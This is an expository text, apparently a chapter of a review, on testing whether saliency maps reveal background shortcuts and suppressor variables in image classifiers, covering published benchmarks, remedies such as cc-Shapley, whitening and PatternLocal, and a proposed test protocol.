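Attribution on the background is a mistake only if the network ignores the background, and many networks use it. If most wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, the snow predicts the label and becomes a shortcut. A background can also help without predicting the label, for example by showing how bright the light was when it fell on the object. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in other inputs. A faithful map marks the background in both cases, but only the shortcut means that the network has learned the wrong thing.

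### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test images usually contain the same accidental patterns as the training images, so accuracy stays high. One of its examples is a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

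In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) checked whether saliency maps reveal a deliberately planted shortcut. They put birds on photographs of sky and dogs on photographs of bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it only sky or bamboo, it still chose the matching class 97% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The first version puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, and a random map scored almost zero. The second version weights the background by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. Every method scored between 0.78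 and 0.98 against this version, and the researchers conclude that the methods can identify the shortcut.

However, a method that simply traces the bamboo stems would do well on the second comparison, because the stems look the same with and without a dog. The first comparison assumes that the network ignores the animals, but the bird and the sky predicted the label equally well in training, so the network may have used both. The published scores also cover only the network with the shortcut, and a network that ignores the sky might produce similar maps, as happened in the watermark study.

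In a user study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. With Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for the network with the background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut network's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the network anyway.

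### Noise on the object or around it

A more direct way to measure reliance on the background is to damage it and see what happens to accuracy. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and computed the relative foreground sensitivity:

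RFS = (a_b − a_f) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_b is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_f the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, RFS is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, and the object matters more than the background.

All the networks were more than 90% accurate on clean images, but their RFS varied widely. On average they were more sensitive to noise on the object, but for some photographs, particularly of ships and birds, noise in the background disrupted classification more. Among the convolutional networks, those with adversarial training had the lowest RFS. Such training had improved some of the maps in SMERF, so it may improve maps on black backgrounds while also making a network more dependent on backgrounds.

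Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects. The average overlap was similar for all the networks despite the large differences in RFS, so it did not reflect most of the differences measured by the noise test. The maps were more useful for finding individual shortcuts. When the researchers looked for photographs in which the object was barely more salient than its surroundings, or less salient, they found networks that used water to recognise ships and twigs to recognise birds.

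Recent work on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, suggests that the problem is smaller but remains. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is less affected by misleading visual features than linear classifiers are, and that larger versions are less affected than smaller ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that accuracy still dropped sharply for some classes. Mostly the same classes lost accuracy in every version, which suggests that the dependence comes more from the classes and their data than from any particular network. Exceptions included a class that lost about 20% of its accuracy in one version and 80% in another.

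Newer detection methods compare many images or several networks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in small photographs and mapped which pixels of the training images had influenced a prediction. As the patch became more common in training, more of the most influential 10% of pixels fell inside it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses a statistical test to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset.

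### A pixel that helps without predicting the label

Suppressors are easiest to understand in an image with two pixels. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the pixel values are

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian noise with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. (Brightness is measured from the average, so it can be negative.) Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, use this example to study suppressors.

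Pixel 2 contains only noise, so a classifier that sees nothing else is right 50% of the time. A classifier that uses the sign of pixel 1 is right 84% of the time. But pixel 2 also shows roughly what the noise in pixel 1 is, so the classifier can subtract some multiple k of it:

S = x₁ − k·x₂ = y + (n₁ − k·n₂)

The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 1.6k + k², which is smallest at k = 0.8. The variance is then 0.36, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6 and accuracy rises to 95%, the highest any classifier can reach on these data. The best weights are therefore 1 for pixel 1 and −0.8 for pixel 2, even though pixel 2 is unrelated to the label.

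Suppose x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1.5. Pixel 1 alone would give the label −1, but the corrected score is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1, so the classifier predicts +1. Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero both assign −0.2 to pixel 1 and 1.2 to pixel 2. The map therefore shows pixel 2 as the only reason for the prediction and pixel 1 as weak evidence against it. This describes the calculation correctly, but anyone who used the map to find where the label is visible would wrongly choose pixel 2.

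The next table shows how the same classifier does when the pixels change after training.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both pixels as in training | 95% |
| Pixel 2 set to 0 | 84% |
| Pixel 2 replaced by unrelated noise | 78% |
| Images without the shared noise, so that pixel 2 is 0 and pixel 1 is cleaner | 95% |
| Pixel 1 set to 0 | 50% |

The last row shows how a suppressor differs from a shortcut. Without pixel 1, this classifier can only guess, whereas the bird and dog network was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone. Replacing the background with an unrelated one reduces accuracy in both cases, so such a drop doesn't prove there is a shortcut.

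Clark and colleagues point out that a network that uses their watermark only as a suppressor wouldn't necessarily lose accuracy on images without it, as the fourth row illustrates. They conclude that attribution alone can't distinguish this use of the watermark from a shortcut.

### Lighting and smoothed noise

In a photograph, the shared noise could be the lighting. Suppose a network has to tell pale objects from dark ones. A pale object in the shade can look as dark as a dark object in the sun, but the wall behind the object shows how strong the light is. The network can correct for the lighting by comparing the object with the wall, even if pale and dark objects appear equally often in sun and shade. The principle is the same as for additive noise, but lighting multiplies brightness, so the network would need something closer to division than subtraction.

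This works only if the background noise is correlated with the noise on the object. When both variances are 1, the best k equals this correlation. White noise has independent pixels, so the best k is zero and using the background doesn't help the model.

Smoothing changes this because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the noise around it, and nearby pixels average over many of the same values. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues use a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Away from the image border, the correlation between two pixels at distance d is then exp(−d²/400), which is 0.998 for adjacent pixels, 0.78 at 10 pixels and 0.37 at 20. A background pixel 10 pixels from the shape can therefore be almost as useful as pixel 2 in the example.

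Suppression could explain both the halos around shapes on smoothed noise and why the linear task was easier to classify there even though the maps were mostly worse. It is less likely to explain the poor results on baseball stadiums, because Kim and colleagues' objects are plain white and have no noise to cancel, whereas the shapes in *XAI-TRIS* are mixed with the background and contain its noise. The stadium photographs also couldn't serve as shortcuts if they were assigned without regard to the label. A network might still use the surroundings to tell a white box from a floodlight.

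### Should a suppressor get any importance?

Haufe, Wilming and Clark have argued in several papers that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate the danger with a blood test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to fast but ate breakfast, and the measured glucose is

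G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. If G is 125 and the patient ate nothing, diabetes is the likely explanation. If the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, breakfast explains the same reading. Knowing about the breakfast improves the diagnosis, so the Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative importance for diabetes. A reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, although the two are unrelated in the example.

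The model does use the suppressor. A map that gave pixel 2 no importance would suggest that a new background is harmless, when it lowers accuracy from 95% to 78%. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) partly accept this argument in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They fit their method to the model's output instead of the true label, because fitting it to the label would explain the task and not the model.

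Another objection is that two features can matter jointly when neither is associated with the label alone. Let X₁ and X₂ each be −1 or +1 at random, and let the label be their product. Knowing X₁ alone leaves the label at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it. If we score each feature separately, both get zero. Martin and Haufe use the same product to show that scoring features one at a time isn't enough. (Their printed version has the values 0 and 1, for which it fails, because X₁ = 1 alone raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5.)

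TextBox contains a similar case. Under Complex-CR2, the large box determines whether the small box or the letter matters. Half of the buckets with a large box have label 1, as do half of those without one, so the large box has no association with the label if the buckets have equal weight. But a network can't follow the rule without the large box, and Kim and colleagues count it as relevant.

The strict requirement also fails for the XOR task in *XAI-TRIS*. Each shape brightens or darkens the background equally often in both classes, so none of its pixels predicts the label alone, and the correct map would be empty. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are associated with the label "by construction". They write that their correct map for this task matches the statistical definition, but that is true only if we consider pixels in combination.

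Which view is right depends on what the map is for. A doctor who wants to know where a disease is visible in a scan needs the association view. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from one brain region and uses a sensor over an unaffected region to remove noise. Marking the unaffected region on the map could make it look diseased. An engineer who wants to know whether the network will still work with a different sensor or background needs to see everything the network uses, including suppressors.

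Finding a shortcut requires showing that the network uses the background and that the background predicts the label. A saliency map can help only with the first. One way to check the second is to train a separate classifier on backgrounds alone.

The dispute also affects how we read benchmark scores. *XAI-TRIS* counts attribution to a suppressor as an error, so a map may score low on smoothed noise partly because it describes the network correctly. A low score still means the map is a poor guide to where the shape is.

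### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley is an attempt to keep joint effects while giving suppressors no credit. Ordinary Shapley values, in the version they discuss, measure how much a feature X changes the expected label when we have already observed some other features, the context C:

E[Y | X, C] − E[Y | C]

They then average this change over all possible contexts. In cc-Shapley, the context consists of features that someone has set to a value, written do(C):

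E[Y | X, do(C)] − E[Y | do(C)]

If someone sets the patient's glucose to 125 with an infusion, the reading is no longer evidence of diabetes, and knowing what the patient ate for breakfast doesn't help interpret it. Carbohydrate therefore gets zero importance. If someone sets the breakfast instead, the glucose reading remains informative, and knowing what the patient ate makes it more so. Glucose gets the credit for that improvement. In the product example, setting a feature has the same effect as observing it, so both features keep their importance.

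In a second simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative importance for diabetes, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive importance, as expected. Martin and Haufe also tested the idea on protein measurements but not on images.

The method would be difficult to apply to images. It needs to know which variables cause which others, and each variable must mean the same thing throughout the data, but a given pixel may show grass in one photograph and a face in the next. It also averages over every combination of the other features, which for a 64 by 64 image means 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ combinations per pixel.

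Breakfast directly raises glucose, whereas the wall and the object brighten together because the same light affects both. This violates Martin and Haufe's assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Their formula also describes how the features relate to the true label, so it can't show whether a particular network has learned a shortcut.

### Removing the correlations before training

Suppression depends on correlated pixels, so one possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening transforms the data so that all pixels are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Clark and colleagues tested five such transforms, one of which whitens only partially, on 8 by 8 versions of the *XAI-TRIS* images. They trained new networks on each transformed dataset and compared 16 saliency methods.

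Smoothed noise again reduced the precision of the maps. Three closely related transforms (sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation), which all change the pixels as a group, restored it almost to the level for white noise. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less. Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in order and removes from each one what the earlier pixels predict, while partial regression removes what all the other pixels predict. The benefit also varied between saliency methods and networks.

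In the two-pixel example, the ranking is reversed. Partial regression is the only transform that gives pixel 2 a weight of exactly zero. Sphering reduces it from 0.8 to about 0.37 of pixel 1's weight. Cholesky whitening leaves it at about 0.69 if pixel 1 comes first, but reduces it to zero if pixel 2 comes first. Clark and colleagues tried only one pixel order on the images, starting from the top left, which may be why Cholesky whitening did poorly there. They also point out that partial regression doesn't fully remove suppressors when there are more than two pixels. They conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

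Even the perfect result for two pixels has limited value, because whitening moves the use of the background into a step that the map doesn't cover. Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.8·x₂, the same correction that the classifier used to make. The classifier now needs only the new pixel 1, so the map is clean. But the complete system still uses the original pixel 2, and its accuracy still falls to 78% if unrelated noise replaces that pixel. Whitening also requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

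### Covariance instead of weights

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, leaves the network as it is. It builds on an earlier idea of Haufe's for linear models, which is to replace each pixel's weight with its covariance with the model's output. The weight shows how the model uses the pixel, and the covariance shows whether the pixel varies together with the result. For the two-pixel classifier, S = x₁ − 0.8·x₂, and the covariances are

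Cov(x₁, S) = 2 − 0.8 · 0.8 = 1.36

Cov(x₂, S) = 0.8 − 0.8 · 1 = 0

The suppressor gets exactly zero, although its weight is −0.8.

A deep network has no single set of linear weights, so PatternLocal first uses a method such as LIME to fit a linear model around the image being explained. It then computes how each pixel or patch varies with the linear model's output across training images, counting nearby images more heavily.

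Gjølbye and colleagues tested this on a problem in which two features predict the label only together and a third is a suppressor. LIME, the Gradient and a version of SHAP gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none and still gave importance to the other two. An explanation method can therefore remove a suppressor without losing joint effects, at least on a problem this small.

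One experiment with PatternLocal isolates the effect of correlated backgrounds better than the original *XAI-TRIS* comparison did. It gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task while keeping the strength of the shapes fixed, so weaker shapes can't explain a drop in scores. As the share of smoothed noise rose, the scores of all the other methods fell, but PatternLocal's stayed stable.

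On the full-size images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other saliency methods in the XOR task and for moving shapes. But the edge filters did as well or better for moving shapes on smoothed noise.

The results for brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. When Gjølbye and colleagues scored the complete maps, PatternLocal put 3% of its attribution on the lesions, compared with 11% for Integrated Gradients. When they kept only the parts of each map with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance. But its share on the lesions was still 17%, compared with 46% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied widely from scan to scan. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods therefore depends on the measure and the cut-off.

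The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answer on separate images. PatternLocal had four settings, whereas Gradient and DeepLIFT had none. Real images have no known answer to tune against. Haufe is a co-author of *XAI-TRIS* and of all three proposed remedies, so a test by another group would be valuable.

PatternLocal may not suit ordinary photographs. It compares the same position across many training images, which makes sense for brain scans because they are aligned. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that this may fail for natural images, where objects and backgrounds are in different places in each image.

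## Changing the background one property at a time

Replacing a black background with stadium photographs changes its brightness, detail and contents at once. Kim and colleagues also trained new networks for the photographs, and in *XAI-TRIS* the strength of the shapes often changed along with the background. A cleaner test would keep the objects, the rule and the scores fixed and give the background one property of a photograph at a time. The protocol below is a proposal for such a test that combines parts of published experiments, but it isn't an established benchmark.

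### From black to photographs in six backgrounds

The test starts with the TextBox objects and the large-box rule. Every background except black has an average brightness of 0.4, and the four textured backgrounds have the same standard deviation, 0.1. Very few pixels in these backgrounds are therefore completely black or as bright as the white objects. The last two columns of the table give the approximate PAFL, calculated from the formulas, of two model-free controls for an image with only the large box.

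| Background | What it adds to the row above | Raw image | Laplace filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uniform grey | background pixels that aren't zero | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| White noise | independent variation at every pixel | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed noise | neighbouring pixels that resemble each other | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Scrambled photographs | the mix of coarse and fine detail in photographs | 0.06 | must be measured |
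| Intact photographs | outlines, objects, very bright or dark spots | 0.06 | must be measured |

The raw image loses almost all its PAFL at the first step. It loses no more after that because the average brightness stays the same. The Laplace filter keeps its score on a grey background, loses it on white noise and recovers most of it on smoothed noise. If a method's scores follow either pattern, its maps may depend more on brightness or edges than on the network.

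Comparing grey with black backgrounds tests the zero-pixel effect, in which several methods automatically give black pixels a score of zero, without adding clutter. But grey also reduces the contrast between box and background from 1 to 0.6. Repeating both tests with 0.4 subtracted from every pixel value, and the reference input still at 0, separates the zero-pixel effect from the effect of contrast. Grey is then 0 and black is −0.4, but the contrast in each test is unchanged. If the zero-pixel effect causes the difference, the advantage should move from black to grey. The images in *XAI-TRIS* are also centred on zero, so a plain grey background would have the same advantage there as black has in TextBox.

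White noise shows how a method copes with clutter that has no pattern. Smoothed noise can also act as a suppressor, but not when the boxes are opaque white, because those boxes contain none of the noise. Translucent boxes are therefore worth testing as well. If a method does worse on smoothed noise only when the boxes are translucent, that suggests suppression.

Phase scrambling uses the fact that any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. A Fourier transform finds the strength of each pattern and its position, or phase. Scrambling keeps the strengths and randomises the positions:

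scrambled image = F⁻¹(|F(b)| · e^(iφ))

where F is the Fourier transform, b the photograph and φ the random phases. The result looks like clouds, with the same spatial frequencies as the photograph but no recognisable objects. Its average brightness and standard deviation also stay the same. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, use a generic version called 1/f noise, in which the strength of each pattern falls in proportion to its frequency.

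The step from scrambled to intact photographs restores outlines and objects, but also isolated bright spots, such as floodlights, which scrambling spreads out. To check whether brightness alone explains a drop at this step, one can replace the scrambled image's pixel values with the photograph's, matching them by brightness rank. Photographs with writing in them are unsuitable for testing the letter rule, because a scoreboard, for example, may contain an A or a B.

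Some benchmarks test only the most cluttered end of this range. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, puts circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes don't predict the shape, so the paper treats all attribution on them as an error, but the network might respond to them anyway. A poor score also can't show whether the crowd's outlines, its fine detail or its non-zero pixels caused the problem.

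### How many maps, and how precise a result

With 500 test images in each of the 12 buckets and on each of the six backgrounds, the test needs

12 × 6 × 500 = 36,000 maps

per method and network. Half the buckets have a large box, so 18,000 maps have a PAFL. The others show where the attribution goes when there is nothing to mark. Integrated Gradients with 50 points along its path needs 1.8 million derivative calculations for the full set. Testing 15 methods on five networks takes 2.7 million maps. This is feasible because the networks are small. Kim and colleagues ran their pipeline on a machine with a single 8 GB graphics card.

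We can place the objects once for each test image, reuse that layout on all six backgrounds, and subtract the PAFL on one background from the PAFL on another for the same objects. If PAFL varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, and scores for the same layout on two backgrounds have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval on the average difference for one bucket is about ±0.008. With different layouts on each background, the interval would be about ±0.019, and we would need 2,500 images per background to narrow it to ±0.008.

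Those intervals describe one network. Another network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, may give a different result, and testing more images can't reduce that uncertainty. If the average difference varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval is ±0.062 with five networks and ±0.036 with ten. The safest method is to average over the images for each network, then compute the interval from those averages.

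In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each version of the data and analysed them with mixed models, which can separate variation between groups from other variation. Whether the watermark had been informative in training made little difference to its attribution, but the probability of such a result by chance was below 10⁻¹⁶. With enough images, even a difference too small for any user to notice becomes statistically significant, so a reported difference needs a size and an interval as well as a significance test.

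For the large-box rule, 2,000 training photographs are enough to use each one once in every bucket. Each photograph then appears equally often with both labels, so it can't become a shortcut. Testing on 500 other photographs prevents the network from benefiting from memorised pictures. If all 12 test buckets reuse the same 500 photographs, the results for images with the same background aren't independent. The calculation has to group them, as Bersch and colleagues did when they clustered their errors by background and object.

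Using different photographs for training and testing doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts. When Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from test photographs and filled the gaps, six standard classifiers still named the missing object in 13.3% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Aquatic animals, for example, appear in water in both training and test photographs. The proposed test removes such patterns by using each photograph equally often with both labels.

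### One network for all backgrounds, or one for each

Training a separate network for each background resembles ordinary practice, because each network is tested on the kind of image it was trained on. But a lower PAFL on photographs might then come from differences in the networks' weights rather than from the background. Training one network on all six backgrounds avoids this problem, because every map in the comparison then explains the same network. This takes 144,000 training images if each bucket keeps its 2,000 images per background.

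This doesn't guarantee that the network follows the same rule everywhere. It could ignore a plain background and still react to floodlights in a stadium. The clear boxes on black in the mixture could also teach it to rely on the box more than a network trained only on photographs would.

The shared network is better for the main comparison because each network's general tendencies cancel when we subtract its scores on one background from its scores on the other. Separate networks for black backgrounds and intact photographs can serve as a check. If the drop appears only with separate networks, training on photographs has probably changed the network. If the drop is similar in both designs, different weights are a less likely explanation.

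### Equal strength or equal accuracy

A test can keep the strength of the objects fixed or adjust it to reach a certain accuracy, as Clark and colleagues did. Their way of adjusting it has a side effect. In the tasks that add the shape to the background, the image is

x = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

after both parts have been brought to the same overall scale. Raising α therefore strengthens the shape and weakens the background. For the moving shapes, the ratio α/(1 − α) was 1.35 on white noise, 0.60 on smoothed noise and 1.5 on photographs. The shapes on smoothed noise were less than half as strong, relative to their background, as those on white noise.

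It is better to change only the pixels inside the object. With opacity w, a white object over a background pixel b has the value

x = b + w · (1 − b)

and the rest of the image stays as it was. The object is invisible when w = 0 and completely white when w = 1.

With opaque white boxes, the networks will probably be close to 100% accurate on every background, as they were in most of SMERF. Boxes of equal strength then give nearly equal accuracy, although two networks with perfect accuracy may still differ in confidence. With translucent boxes, a test needs one series with the same w on every background and another with w set separately for each background so that accuracy is always, say, 90%.

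Suppose, using invented numbers, that PAFL falls from 0.80 on white noise to 0.60 on photographs at the same opacity, but only to 0.76 at equal accuracy. Most of the drop would then disappear when the photographs are no harder to classify than the noise. This would show that the saliency method does badly when the task is hard, not that photographs are a special problem. Its poor performance would still matter, because users of real photographs can't make their objects easier to see.

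### Black is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs

TextBox provides thousands of training images with black backgrounds, but a classifier trained on photographs has had hardly any, so black isn't a neutral background for it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of an image can itself bias the tools people use to examine models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model that seems to base its prediction on the pattern of blacked-out patches rather than on what remains visible. It adds that filling a region with an average colour doesn't necessarily remove information, so grey doesn't solve the problem.

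Bersch and colleagues measured how well such classifiers recognise objects without their usual surroundings. They cut objects out of photographs, put them on black, white or 1/f noise backgrounds, and tested 35 pretrained networks. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with little difference between the three backgrounds. The missing context and the unfamiliar look of the images may both contribute to this drop, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

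The network's accuracy differs little between black and 1/f noise backgrounds, so if a saliency method's maps are much worse on one than on the other, lower accuracy can't be the main reason. But the network may still reach the same answers in different ways on the two backgrounds.

For a classifier trained on photographs, the intact photograph is the natural starting point, and replacing its background with black is a large change. A good saliency map on a black background shows that the method can explain the network's response to an unusual image, but the network may use other pixels when the object is in its normal surroundings.

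### Swapping the background and removing the object

Saliency maps can't tell us whether a network really uses the background, since they are what we are testing. A more direct check is to keep the object fixed, put another background behind it and measure how much the output changes. Let m(o, b) be the score for label 1 minus the score for label 0, with objects o on background b. Then

background effect = average of |m(o, b) − m(o, b′)|

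object effect = average of |m(o, b) − m(o without the large box, b)|

where b′ is another background of the same kind. Suppose m is about 6 with the large box and −6 without it, so the object effect is 12. If a new photograph changes m by 0.3 on average, the background hardly matters. If it changes m by 5, the network may still answer every image correctly, but it clearly uses the background.

We can remove the box by restoring the background pixels behind it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that deleting a region produces an image unlike the model's training data, and that using pixels from a paired source image avoids this. With generated images, we always have the matching background. Under the large-box rule, the training data also include many images without the box. For the letter rule, however, every training image contains a letter, so it is better to replace the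 A with a B and check that the network's answer changes.

Bersch and colleagues placed objects on 260 backgrounds, ranging from closely related to the object to completely unrelated. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least related pairs, and it fell for all 35 networks. But for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related, so a check with only a few backgrounds could give the wrong impression of a network.

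The editing itself can also affect the classifier's output. *Noise or Signal* (2020) deals with this by comparing two sets of edited photographs. In one, each object has a new background from its own class, and in the other, a background from a random class. The paper measures reliance on backgrounds as the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Since both contain pasted objects, most effects of the pasting cancel.

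Moayeri and colleagues' test, which adds noise to the object and the background separately, can serve as a second check. They repeated the noise ten times for each image and noise strength, for a total of 350,000 trials per network. Noise can reveal that a network uses fine detail in the background, but it leaves the general scene recognisable, so swapping the background is a better test for a shortcut such as "stadium".

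### From the pattern to a diagnosis

The table below applies these checks to four invented cases. Every image contains one box of 100 pixels, which the network must classify as pale or dark, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The lighting varies from image to image. A matched swap changes the background and its lighting, and relights the box to match. A mismatched swap makes the same change to the background but leaves the box's pixels as they were.

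| Diagnosis (invented case) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Box removed | Matched swap | Mismatched swap | PAFL | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 98% | 75% | 70% | 69% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Suppressor | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Method artefact | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Faint spread | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 0.30 | 0.95 |

In the shortcut case, most pale boxes in the training data were in stadiums and most dark ones were on lawns, so the network can often predict the label from the scene alone. Swapping one kind of scene for the other causes many errors, whether or not the lighting matches.

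In the suppressor case, a new scene lowers accuracy only if the lighting on the box doesn't change to match, because the background then gives the wrong information about the light.

With a method artefact, none of the swaps affects the network, but the map gives its highest values to floodlights. PAFL and IOU are the same as in the shortcut case, so the maps alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

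When attribution spreads faintly over the background, a background pixel gets on average about 6% as much attribution as a box pixel, so the box still stands out clearly despite the low PAFL.

The step at which the scores fall also helps identify the cause. A drop between black and grey suggests the zero-pixel effect, and a drop between white and smoothed noise suggests suppression. A shortcut based on scene type should appear mainly on intact photographs, but it could already appear on scrambled ones, because stadiums and lawns differ in how much fine detail they have and scrambling preserves this difference.

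Real results will often be less clear than these. A background can both predict the label and show the lighting, which would combine the first two rows. A network might also recognise the label from either the box or the scene alone, so that removing the box or putting it on plain grey has little effect. Only a swap that puts the box in a scene typical of another label shows what the network does when the two disagree.

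A mismatched swap produces an oddly lit picture, which might cause errors even in a network that doesn't use the background. This explanation is hard to rule out if accuracy falls only a little. The evidence for a suppressor is stronger if the errors follow the direction of the light, so that the network more often classifies a box as dark when the background is brighter.

The diagnosis of a method artefact depends on a swap showing no effect, but a swap can miss a small effect. If the map highlights a floodlight, a useful follow-up is to replace only the floodlight with the surrounding sky and measure the change in m. A clear change means the map was at least partly right. If m stays the same, the case against the method is stronger, although the floodlight might still matter in combination with something else still in the picture.

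## Moving to composite, rendered and altered photographs

A stadium photograph with a white box on it is still very different from the images whose classifications people want explained. It becomes harder to know the correct saliency map as test images become more like those images.

Treating hand-drawn outlines on ordinary photographs as correct maps repeats the mistake of the pointing game, though it would be the easiest approach. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the part of a picture that makes its label true from the part that influences the model, and an outline gives only the first. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep. A faithful map of the landscape has to mark the parts that influenced the classifier, even though the picture contains no sheep to outline.

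To get a correct map, researchers have to change the images or labels so that the network can't do its task without a known region, because more careful outlines wouldn't be enough.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene and made 1,000 images of each pair. They trained two networks on these images, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene.

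To check what each network used, they removed the object or replaced the scene with grey. Guessing gives 10%.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The results near 10% do not rule out a strong effect of the scene on a network's scores. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so no network could name the missing object from the scene alone. The 93.1% is more informative because it shows that the object network can do without the scene. However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that such altered images differ from the training data, so the network may behave unpredictably on them.

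Yang and Kim claim only that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, not that they know how important each pixel is. They measure how much more attribution the object gets in the object network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the saliency methods, while Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

They also compared each image with and without the pasted object, using the scene network. Removing objects slightly raised the accuracy, so the pasted object should get less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the Gradient method gave this result most often.

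For another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's class scores, though the dog was still clearly visible. In over 80% of the images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the Gradient gave the dog's region much more attribution than before it was added. They blame this partly on multiplying by the input. Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but it tends to highlight edges, and it marked the dog too.

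A comparison between two networks can't show that either map is correct, because a method could put far too much attribution on the scene in both maps and still produce a difference in the right direction.

Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, with dogs in 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the scene classes, but these also provide only roughly two levels of importance. Bamboo forests always contained a dog, which should matter less as dogs become common in other classes. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to 60% of the classes, and made almost no difference from 70% upwards.

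Pasting has another weakness, which Zhou and colleagues describe for cut-out animals. A dog-shaped hole in a background shows that the missing object is a dog, so a network can recognise the object partly from the background pixels along its edge. A strict mask counts attribution to those pixels as an error.

### Rendered scenes with questions

Arras and colleagues render complete scenes instead of pasting objects. Each image in their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, shows three to ten solid shapes on a grey surface, with varying colours, materials, sizes and lighting. The network receives a picture and a written question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers.

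The relevant object depends on the question, so another question about the same picture requires a different map. A method that marks every prominent object will therefore often be wrong. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions with one relevant object each. A program generates the questions and records which objects they refer to, so nobody has to draw masks by hand.

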